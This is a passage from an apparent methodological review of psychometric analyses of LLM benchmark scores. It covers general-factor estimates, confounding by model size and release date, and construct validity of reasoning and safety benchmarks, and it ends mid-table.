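In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 open models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, but nine of the tests were built from parts of MMLU, and the three general-knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. Using tests this similar makes a general factor more likely to appear.

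Their planned confirmatory model, which had four groups of abilities under a general one, failed because it gave negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. The final model had a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between similar tests. It fitted much better, but the researchers chose it after seeing the data, so it needs confirming on other AI models.

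Later papers give this general factor's share of the variance as either 66% or 85%. The correct figure for the 2024 article is 66% of the total variance in the 12 tests. The general factor's squared loadings add up to 7.87, and 7.87 / 12 is 65.6%.

The 85% comes from an earlier version of the work, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023). It is also a share of total variance, but for 1,232 models and a different set of tests. Ilić had dropped more than half of the original 60 tests because too many models scored near chance on them. Such scores are mostly noise, so removing those tests tends to raise the average correlation, which was 0.84 among the tests that remained.

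A good part of the gap between 66% and 85% also comes from the difference in statistical method. Ilić reported the first unrotated factor, which captures as much shared variance as a single factor can, whereas the 2024 model assigns some of that variance to the smaller factor and the extra links. On the 2024 data, the first principal component would account for at least 75% of the variance.

### Studies of newer models

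Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the most factors, eight, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, which they have since revised. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and averaged each score over three prompts. They chose the number of factors using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and applied a varimax rotation. The factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

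Some of the eight factors are much better supported than others. Nine tasks load at 0.78 or more on general language understanding. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14% of the task's variance. In random data with 60 models and 44 tasks, eigenvalues can reach about 3.4, so passing the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1 is weak evidence that a factor is real.

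The researchers checked the factors' stability by leaving out a random 30% of the models, and the factors turned by less than 14 degrees. This is some evidence that the factors are more than noise, but each reduced sample still contained 42 of the original models, often including relatives of those left out. The researchers do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

They also repeated the work with PCA, and beyond the first dimension the components often looked quite different from the factors, with similarities between 0.29 and 0.93, where 1 means identical. In Ilić's 2023 analysis, by contrast, models' scores on the single factor and on the first component correlated at 0.99. The choice between PCA and factor analysis hardly affects which models rank highest on a strong general factor, but it can change what the smaller dimensions seem to measure.

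*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 current benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

Zhu's August 2026 study also found one factor under parallel analysis, the Kaiser rule and the scree plot. This agrees with the March result, but both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and many of their benchmarks overlap, so they are closer to two analyses of one source than to independent replications.

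### Why the counts differ

The last column of this table applies the cut-off formula to each study.

| Study | Models × benchmarks | Main rule | Factors | Random cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Hull method | 3 | 3.9 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller | 1.3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 | 3.4 |
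| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 1.6 |
| Zhu | 96 × 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 1.8 |

The two studies with the most benchmarks found the most factors. Part of this difference is legitimate, since an analysis can only find a factor that several benchmarks share. If only one of ten benchmarks uses long documents, for example, the analysis can't find a long-document factor, because that skill is counted in the benchmark's unique variance. But those two studies also had the fewest models per benchmark and did not use parallel analysis, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is real.

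Parallel analysis can support more than one factor even when the first is dominant. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis supported up to three. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns found five factors in Open LLM Leaderboard scores. The first factor's share of the variance and the number of factors therefore cannot substitute for each other.

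Small samples can hide real factors as well as produce spurious ones. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) applied parallel analysis to 19 behavioural traits in versions of three language models. The analysis supported three or four factors with 73 to 89 versions of a model, but only one or two with 14 to 18. The smaller samples also covered fewer kinds of training, so sample size may not be the only reason for the difference.

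Replacing a benchmark's missing scores with its average weakens its correlations with other benchmarks. If half of its scores are missing at random, this method lowers a correlation of 0.8 with a complete benchmark to about 0.57. Ilić used this method, but only 0.02% of his data were missing, so it made no practical difference. Zhu instead used only the 96 of 421 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and limits the conclusions to that group.

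Other methods predict missing scores from a small number of dimensions. The completed table may then look simpler than a table of real scores would, because the filled-in values were chosen to fit those dimensions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose matrix was sparse, hid some of the known scores and found that two dimensions predicted them best. Testing against real scores avoids the circularity, but with so little data it may be impossible to estimate a third dimension well enough for it to improve the predictions.

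Prediction tests can also support a different number of factors from parallel analysis. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. With linear methods, three factors predicted the four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work better than one factor did, as did two, four and five. The gain from using three factors was modest, at 0.037 in mean squared error for scores with a variance of 1, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees. Still, a dimension too small to pass a cut-off can apparently contain useful information.

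### How the range of models changes the answer

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how much the models differ in ability. Suppose the analyst takes the three benchmarks from earlier that correlate at 0.8 and chooses a group of models with a narrower or wider spread of ability, while everything else stays the same, including the variance of each benchmark's unique part.

| Spread of ability (standard deviation) | Correlation | First component's share |
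|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 0.50 | 67% |
| Original | 0.80 | 87% |
| Twice as wide | 0.94 | 96% |

Adding some very weak models to a table of leading ones can therefore make the general factor look stronger, even though the benchmarks are the same. The same effect makes comparisons with people difficult. Ilić and Gignac note that a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in human test scores, while the one they found in models explained 66%. But their models ranged from very small to very large, and scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their tests were also unusually reliable, which raises correlations further.

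The range can also change the number of factors. In the example with mathematics and coding, part of each score comes from an ability that all four benchmarks share. Halving the standard deviation of that ability, with everything else unchanged, lowers correlations from 0.8 to 0.68 within subjects and from 0.5 to 0.2 between them. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.8 to 1.28, so the Kaiser rule gives two factors instead of one. With several hundred models, parallel analysis would also give two.

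*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that, in real data from 22 models spanning several years, the first component explained 93% of the variance on four older benchmarks. Within single periods, it explained 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the following six months, and 64% for four later ones. Krakauer interprets the fall as growing specialisation, particularly after reasoning models arrived.

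A narrower range could produce the same pattern, especially since the leading models were approaching full marks on some of these benchmarks. The last figure is also too uncertain to interpret, because four models with random scores on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the correlation table, with the number of models behind each correlation. Anyone can then repeat the factor analysis with another rule or rotation. Readers also need to know:

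- which models the analyst included, how many are versions or settings of the same model, and how widely scores vary on each benchmark;
- which benchmarks were candidates, which ones the analyst dropped and why, and whether several come from the same source;
- how many scores were missing, what the analyst did about them, and whether the count changes when only complete rows are used;
- all the eigenvalues with their random cut-offs, and the count under at least one other rule;
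- every loading before and after rotation, including the small ones, and the correlations between factors;
- whether each percentage is a share of total or common variance;
- whether the same factors appear in separate halves of the data, with related models kept together, and in a group of models with a narrower range of ability;
- which decisions came before the analyst saw the results.

Zhu's study illustrates the last point. One hypothesis was that adjusting for release date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed.

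## Working out what the general factor reflects

Benchmarks of quite different skills tend to correlate, and one factor can usually summarise much of that correlation. Factor analysis doesn't reveal where the factor comes from, because several processes would produce the same correlations:

- **One ability.** Models differ in a single underlying ability that helps with nearly every task.
- **Size.** Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do better at everything.
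- **Release date.** Newer models do better at everything, for whatever mix of reasons.
- **Shared training data.** Developers train on much the same web text, and models that learned more from it do better wherever it helps.
- **Everything at once.** Developers work on mathematics, coding and other skills separately, and those who do more work get further on all of them.

These readings can overlap, since making a model bigger might be how developers produce a single general ability. The difference still matters to anyone who uses the scores. If there is one ability, a model with a high score on the general factor should also do well on untested tasks, but if developers have worked on everything at once, it should do well only on the kinds of task they worked on.

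A good statistical fit can't settle the matter. Suppose the skills have nothing in common, but a developer's overall effort raises all of them equally:

score = effort + unique part

This is the one-factor formula with effort in place of the factor. If effort has four times the variance of the unique part, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and one factor fits perfectly.

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people for more than a century. Krakauer cites Thomson, who argued in 1916 that tests correlate when they draw on overlapping samples of many abilities. Suppose two tests each draw on a random 80% of a thousand unrelated skills. They share 64% of the skills, so their scores correlate at 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8.

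### How a third variable produces a correlation

Vocabulary and shoe size correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears. Age is a confounder, a third variable that affects both measurements. The partial correlation estimates what would remain if everyone had the same value of the confounder:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

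Here r₁₂ is the correlation between two benchmarks, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the confounder. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size. Their correlation at fixed size is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.21. In the table, the correlation between the benchmarks stays at 0.85 while their correlation with size varies.

| Each benchmark's correlation with log size | Correlation between benchmarks at fixed size |
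|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 |

When size is a strong predictor, the result depends heavily on how well the analyst has measured size. Parameter counts are an imperfect measure, since two models with the same count may have had very different amounts of training. If the recorded sizes had a reliability of 0.9, the benchmarks' correlation with size would fall from 0.9 to 0.85, and the adjusted correlation would be 0.45 instead of 0.21. The analyst would wrongly conclude that something besides size explained much of the correlation.

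Adjusting for model size can also hide a general ability. If extra parameters give a model this ability, and the ability raises its scores, holding size fixed removes much of the variation the analyst is looking for. A low partial correlation therefore shows that size could account for the correlation between benchmarks, but it does not rule out a general ability. A high partial correlation is easier to interpret if the analyst has measured size well, because something other than size must connect the benchmarks.

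### Adjusting for size

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the compute used to train it. Ruan and colleagues (2024) adapted them to public benchmark scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They reduced the scores of 77 models on 7 benchmarks to three principal components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variance. They assumed that each component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a model family, with a separate slope and intercept for each family.

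These "observational scaling laws" predicted performance on complex tasks better than formulas based on compute or parameter count. This suggests that the first component is related to compute but differs from it, because some model families gain more capability from the same compute than others.

Kearns argues that both this approach and ordinary factor analysis mistake model size for an ability. The thesis analyses 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the common variance. A curve based on log size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

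The thesis's own figures support a weaker conclusion. Recorded size does not explain more than half of the variation in the factor. Removing the fitted effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell by a fifth. According to Kearns, size explained even less of the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study, at 25%.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. Each ability depends partly on log size, and each task score depends on the abilities plus its own error. The model also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model the dominant factor disappears. Two large factors account for 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a third accounts for 14%.

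The dominant factor also split up when Kearns fitted the transformed scores without a size variable, with the three largest factors at 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore does not show that the general factor was only size. The factors in these statistical models can also correlate with one another, and those correlations could still reflect a general ability.

Adding size improved AIC and BIC, which shows that size helps to explain the scores, but not that the general factor consists of size.

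Kearns then tested how well the statistical models predicted scores on a withheld task, withholding each task in turn. Kearns used the models to estimate abilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task, and used that relationship to predict the highest 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
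| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Of the first two versions, the structured one had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a coin tossed 19 times gives at least 12 heads about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task that involves working out sequences of events.

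The gap between the first two rows and the third is much more convincing. Size alone gave the worst prediction on every task, so a model's results on other tasks contain a lot of information that its size does not. However, all 19 tasks come from one benchmark with one answer format, so some of that information may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions more than reasoning.

### Adjusting for size and origin

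In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) adjusted for origin as well as size. They used item-level results for more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, covering all six of its benchmarks. These were BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (informal reasoning in several steps).

The researchers first compared six confirmatory factor models. There were too many items to fit the models to all of them at once, so they fitted the models to 400 random samples of items and combined the results.

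| Structure | Assumption about abilities | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every item | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
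| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A lower RMSEA means a better fit. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The correlated bifactor structure reproduced the correlations best but predicted badly, which suggests overfitting. The researchers preferred the plain bifactor structure, in which

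P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀g + aₖfₖ − b)))

Here g is the general ability, fₖ is the ability specific to benchmark k, the two a's are the item's discriminations, and b sets its difficulty.

Independent factors predicted held-out answers as well as the bifactor structure did, because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict them. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes from the correlations between benchmarks. The bifactor structure fit these better, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.84 against 0.34 for independent factors, though 0.95 is conventionally considered good.

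Even the bifactor result falls short of the usual standard. Hardy and colleagues found that all six structures underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related. A behaviour that affects scores on many benchmarks, such as keeping to the required answer format, could produce these extra correlations. Hardy and colleagues also note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data.

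The researchers then used generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, to divide the variance in scores among four sources: the benchmark and the model's architecture, contributor and type of deployment. "Contributor" means the Hugging Face account that submitted the model, combined with whether the model and its base model were still available. "Deployment" covers choices such as chat training, merging and numerical precision.

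| Source | Share of variance | Share after including size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 46% |
| Contributor | 9% | 8% |
| Architecture | 4% | 6% |
| Deployment | 2% | 1% |
| Combinations of these | 27% | 27% |
| Everything else | 15% | 11% |

The 43% attributed to benchmark reflects only that some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect the ranking of models that all took the same tests. Contributor accounts for about 15% of the remainder and architecture for about 7%. Hardy and colleagues emphasise that contributor matters more than architecture, and this order held when they grouped the models more finely or more coarsely. But the gap shrinks once model size is included, and in a Bayesian version the 95% intervals overlapped heavily (3% to 13% for contributor, 2% to 10% for architecture).

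A contributor effect could reflect better training data, more computing power or a habit of tuning models for the leaderboard, so it fits both the shared-data and the everything-at-once explanations.

**How reliably size helps.** The same analysis let the effect of size vary between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. The reliability of the average effect is

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

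For raw scores this was 0.53, nearly as large as the average slope. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative, meaning that larger models did worse. Differences between benchmarks caused 30% of the variation.

The corresponding figure for the general factor was 0.97, but it measures something different. A single general factor has no separate slopes for different benchmarks, and the researchers calculated this figure from how much the slope changed between random samples of items. They warn that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. The 0.97 means that the link between size and the general factor hardly depends on which items one picks, but this doesn't imply that every contributor gains equally from size.

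After adjusting for deployment and contributor, Hardy and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. It changed the factors specific to the other five benchmarks by between −0.08 and 0.13. Training for instructions and chat, however, raised the factor specific to IFEval by 1.82 units.

So size has a broad effect, and training choices can change one skill without changing the rest. This favours a mixture of the readings. But the adjustment didn't include release date, and newer models of the same size tend to be better.

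The researchers ranked the models by the adjusted general factor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about one in six pairs of models switched order. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. In the bottom 1%, 64% stayed.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise. That is plausible, since the leading models have similar scores, but two features of the method would reorder the top even without noise in the scores. Ranking by the general factor leaves out specific skills, such as following instructions, that count towards the leaderboard average. The regression also pulls each estimate towards what is typical for a model's size, type and contributor, so a small model with outstanding scores loses places even though those scores may reflect real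 ability.

### Adjusting for release date

Krakauer compiled the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Release date alone explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer removed this trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping the differences between the actual scores and the line. These differences show whether a model did better or worse than expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still supported one factor. Zhu adjusted for release date using more models and benchmarks and found a similar fall.

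Release date therefore explains some of the general factor's strength but not its existence. The remainder may reflect model size rather than an ability, because companies release small and large models at the same time. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to adjust for size as well.

There is much less evidence that the general factor has weakened over time. The fall in the first component's share from 92% to 64% depends on the last of Krakauer's four periods, which has only four models. In a cumulative analysis, which adds models in order of release, the share never fell below 90%.

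Krakauer could test only the two middle periods, because the others had too few models. Across five benchmarks, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, equivalent to the average correlation falling from 0.90 to 0.71. Krakauer regards this as real divergence between models, since a period of several months is too short for much of a time trend. But with only seven models in each period, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.09 to 0.95, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

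Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but this average is almost exactly what we would expect if only noise remained. Removing a component with nearly equal weights makes each model's residuals add up to roughly zero, so if some are positive, others have to be negative. With *k* benchmarks and only noise remaining, the average correlation would be −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks.

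Some pairs of benchmarks had large residual correlations: 0.59 for MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 for GSM8K and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer interprets this as a split between reasoning and routine execution, but it could also be a split between hard and easy benchmarks. Parallel analysis did not support a second component.

### Differences between developers

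Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal components analysis to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component has positive weights on every benchmark but explains only about half of the variance, far less than in Krakauer's data. One likely reason is that the benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer use and a factory-building game.

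The second component is borderline in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and its largest negative weights are on two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The title names the component after Claude because the five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, so one could equally name it after that company.

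The method may have made this component look stronger than it is. Epoch AI filled each missing score using the five most similar models, which are often from the same developer. This makes a developer's models look more like each other and less like everyone else's. Including related models also makes parallel analysis too lenient, so the borderline result is weaker still. On the other hand, Anthropic is known for its focus on coding agents, so one would expect its models to be strong in agentic tasks.

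Epoch AI uses the result to compare two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of this work because customers want all of the abilities, so benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

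The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this material if progress on one task carried over to all the others. The spending isn't decisive evidence, though, because the material might be worth buying for the task itself even if the training carried over well.

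The two worlds imply different forecasts. In the contingent world, broad progress continues only as long as developers can pay for improvement on each kind of task.

### Tests that could separate the readings

| Reading | Correlations between benchmarks among models of equal size and date | Result on an unusual new benchmark | Effect of training a model on one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | High | Follows the general factor | Other skills improve too |
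| Size or release date | Near zero | Follows size or date | Other skills stay the same |
| Shared training data | High, if some models learned more from the data | Follows the general factor only if the data covered similar material | Skills that use the same material improve |
| Everything at once | High, if some developers do more work | Unrelated to the general factor | Other skills stay the same |

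Kearns, Krakauer, and Hardy and colleagues all relied on adjustment, the method in the first column of predictions. Substantial correlations remained after each adjustment, which is evidence against size alone or date alone as the explanation. None of them adjusted for size and date together. That would be a stricter test, and it is possible for open models, whose parameter counts and release dates are public. But adjustment can't separate the other three readings, because they all allow high correlations among similar models.

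Epoch AI proposes the test in the second column, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and isn't in the training data, then check whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the well-known "unusual" benchmarks are not a fair sample. Choosing the benchmark before seeing any results would avoid this bias.

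Existing data allow a rough version of the third test. Hugging Face's results table lists the base model of each retrained version, so an analyst can subtract the base model's scores and correlate the gains across benchmarks. The two models share their size and original training data, so the subtraction largely removes the effects of both. If retraining for mathematics also raised scores on following instructions and general knowledge, that would favour the view that the general factor reflects one ability.

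Gains could also be positively correlated because some people retrain models for the whole leaderboard at once, or because a botched retraining damages a model's ability to answer in the right format and so lowers every score. The analyst should therefore leave out models whose scores collapsed and concentrate on those whose documentation names a single target skill.

Researchers could get clearer answers by training several models of one size on different data, or models of different sizes on the same data, and testing them all on the same benchmarks. Kearns suggests altering the circuits in a model that are linked to a particular ability. If changing one circuit affected many unrelated tasks, those tasks would share a mechanism, which correlations between scores can't establish.

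## Checking whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A benchmark's name describes what its makers meant to measure. Factor analysis of average scores can show that a benchmark groups with benchmarks of a different kind, but it can't show whether only some of its items belong there. Multidimensional item response theory uses each model's response to each item, so it can estimate how much success on each item depends on each of several abilities.

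### Several abilities for each item

The two-parameter form gives each item one discrimination. The multidimensional form gives it one for each ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

The θs are the model's abilities, the a's are the item's discriminations on them, and d is the item's easiness. Each further ability adds a term to the sum. The bifactor structure in the previous section is a special case in which each item depends only on the general ability and the ability specific to its own benchmark.

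Briggs's teaching text *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* works through an item that draws on two abilities, with discriminations of 0.55 and 0.30 and an easiness of −0.88. A model with abilities of 0 and 0 has a 29% chance of passing it. The chance is 50% for a model with abilities of 1.6 and 0, 1 and 1.1, or 0 and 2.9. Psychometricians call this form compensatory because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other.

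The compensatory form assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which is sometimes wrong. If a chemistry question is in Welsh, knowing more chemistry won't help a model that can't read Welsh. A partially compensatory form multiplies the probabilities of meeting each requirement, so a model with a 90% chance on the chemistry and a 20% chance on the Welsh passes 18% of the time. Most applied work uses the compensatory form.

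### Why the analyst has to name the axes

As in factor analysis, rotating the axes doesn't change the fit. For Briggs's item and the model with abilities of 1 and 1.1, the weighted sum is 0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.88. After a quarter turn, the item's discriminations are −0.30 and 0.55, the model's abilities are −1.1 and 1, and the sum is still 0.88. Every other angle gives the same sum, and therefore the same chance of success, so we cannot tell from the answers which angle is right.

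The order and direction of the axes are arbitrary too. Briggs fitted a model with two abilities to the answers of 4,493 pupils on 20 reading items, ten on word structure and ten on sentences. In the software's first solution, all 20 items had negative discriminations on the first axis, as if better readers did worse. A varimax rotation made every discrimination positive but put the sentence items, which came second in the data file, on the first axis. An analyst who had labelled the axes in advance, following the order of the file, would have swapped the two labels.

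The alternative is a confirmatory model, as in factor analysis, where the analyst names the abilities before seeing the results and the data can count against those names. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted such a model to the answers of 1,000 open models on all 14,042 MMLU items, with one ability for science and mathematics subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. They conclude that MMLU mixes separable abilities and mainly tests recall of facts rather than reasoning.

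The first conclusion holds in a narrow sense, because two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one. But the two abilities correlate at 0.965, which means they share 93% of their variance, so one score would do for most purposes. The models also ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters. Such a wide range raises correlations, so the abilities might correlate less among leading models. The second conclusion assumes that science subjects test reasoning and all other subjects test recall. Paquin and Jain themselves point out that college biology needs a lot of recall and that formal logic, which MMLU's designers put outside the sciences, needs inference.

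### BenchMIRT: reasoning and safety

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies the exploratory version to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and ten come from Ai2's own safety suite. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main axes, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The table gives the correlations between scores on some of the benchmarks and models' positions on each axis.

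| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety, as published | Safety, axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 | −0.21 |

HarmBench and StrongReject test whether models refuse harmful requests, and Ai2 counts both as well aligned with safety, but their published correlations with the safety axis are strongly negative. This is probably because the axis came out pointing from safe to unsafe, which is harmless because its direction is arbitrary. The last column reverses the axis.

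WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its score here rises when a model refuses or doesn't know the answer. The correlation of −0.89 therefore means that models with stronger reasoning tended to get more of the questions right.

BBQ is meant to test whether models rely on social stereotypes. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any prejudice about age can affect its answer. BBQ scores have a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety, so a low score may mainly show that a model misinterpreted the questions.

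A single benchmark can also contain items that measure different things. HarmBench's requests to reproduce copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, depend much less on the safety axis than its other requests do. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 items are harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would still score 89%. These harmless prompts lean towards reasoning.

Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two axes each time. This rules out an unstable fit, but every repeat used the same models and benchmarks. Ai2 acknowledges that different benchmarks could produce different axes. Each benchmark also helped to define the axis it correlates with. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items. If the analysis used all of them, they made up about a third of the data, and the general reasoning axis would almost inevitably resemble MMLU-Pro.

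Names other than "general reasoning" also fit this axis. It could partly reflect factual knowledge, which MMLU-Pro and WMDP reward, or skill at choosing among listed options, since MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBQ and WMDP are all multiple-choice tests. The format can't be the whole explanation, because MATH requires a written answer and still correlates with the axis at 0.70.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a rule that assumes a model does about as well on each item as on the whole benchmark. That rule ignores differences in item difficulty, which an item response model with a single ability would capture, so the nine-point gain does not show that the second ability helped. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their success on randomly chosen held-out items. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the results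 may not apply to current ones.

### Earlier evidence on safety and capability

Some of these findings have a precedent. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then correlated the capability scores with scores on safety benchmarks, which they had adjusted so that higher always meant safer. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

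| Benchmark | Stated subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Supervising systems that outperform people | 0.78 |
| BBQ, enough information given | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
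| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The WMDP result is close to Ai2's, although the models are different and mostly older. The two BBQ results suggest that Ai2's single figure of 0.85 may combine different results for questions that a model can answer by reading carefully and questions where it should say that it can't tell. The same GPQA questions are used as a safety benchmark here and as a reasoning benchmark in BenchMIRT.

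Ren and colleagues call the underlying mistake the jangle fallacy, assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Their data also show that the opposite assumption, that two things are the same because they share a name, can be wrong. The Brier score and root mean square calibration error are both used to measure calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because its formula also rewards being right, while root mean square calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

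A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Avoiding misconceptions, for example, is useful even if better models do it automatically. The correlation is mainly a reason to doubt claims that a particular safety technique caused an improvement. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark full of noise would have one too.

### Three factors among safety benchmarks

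In their safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated models' abilities separately on each of eight benchmarks, then applied factor analysis to the abilities of the 134 models, out of 192, with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three 77%. The table shows which benchmarks define each of the three factors and how the study marked the answers.

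| Factor | Benchmarks and what they test | Marking |
|---|---|---|
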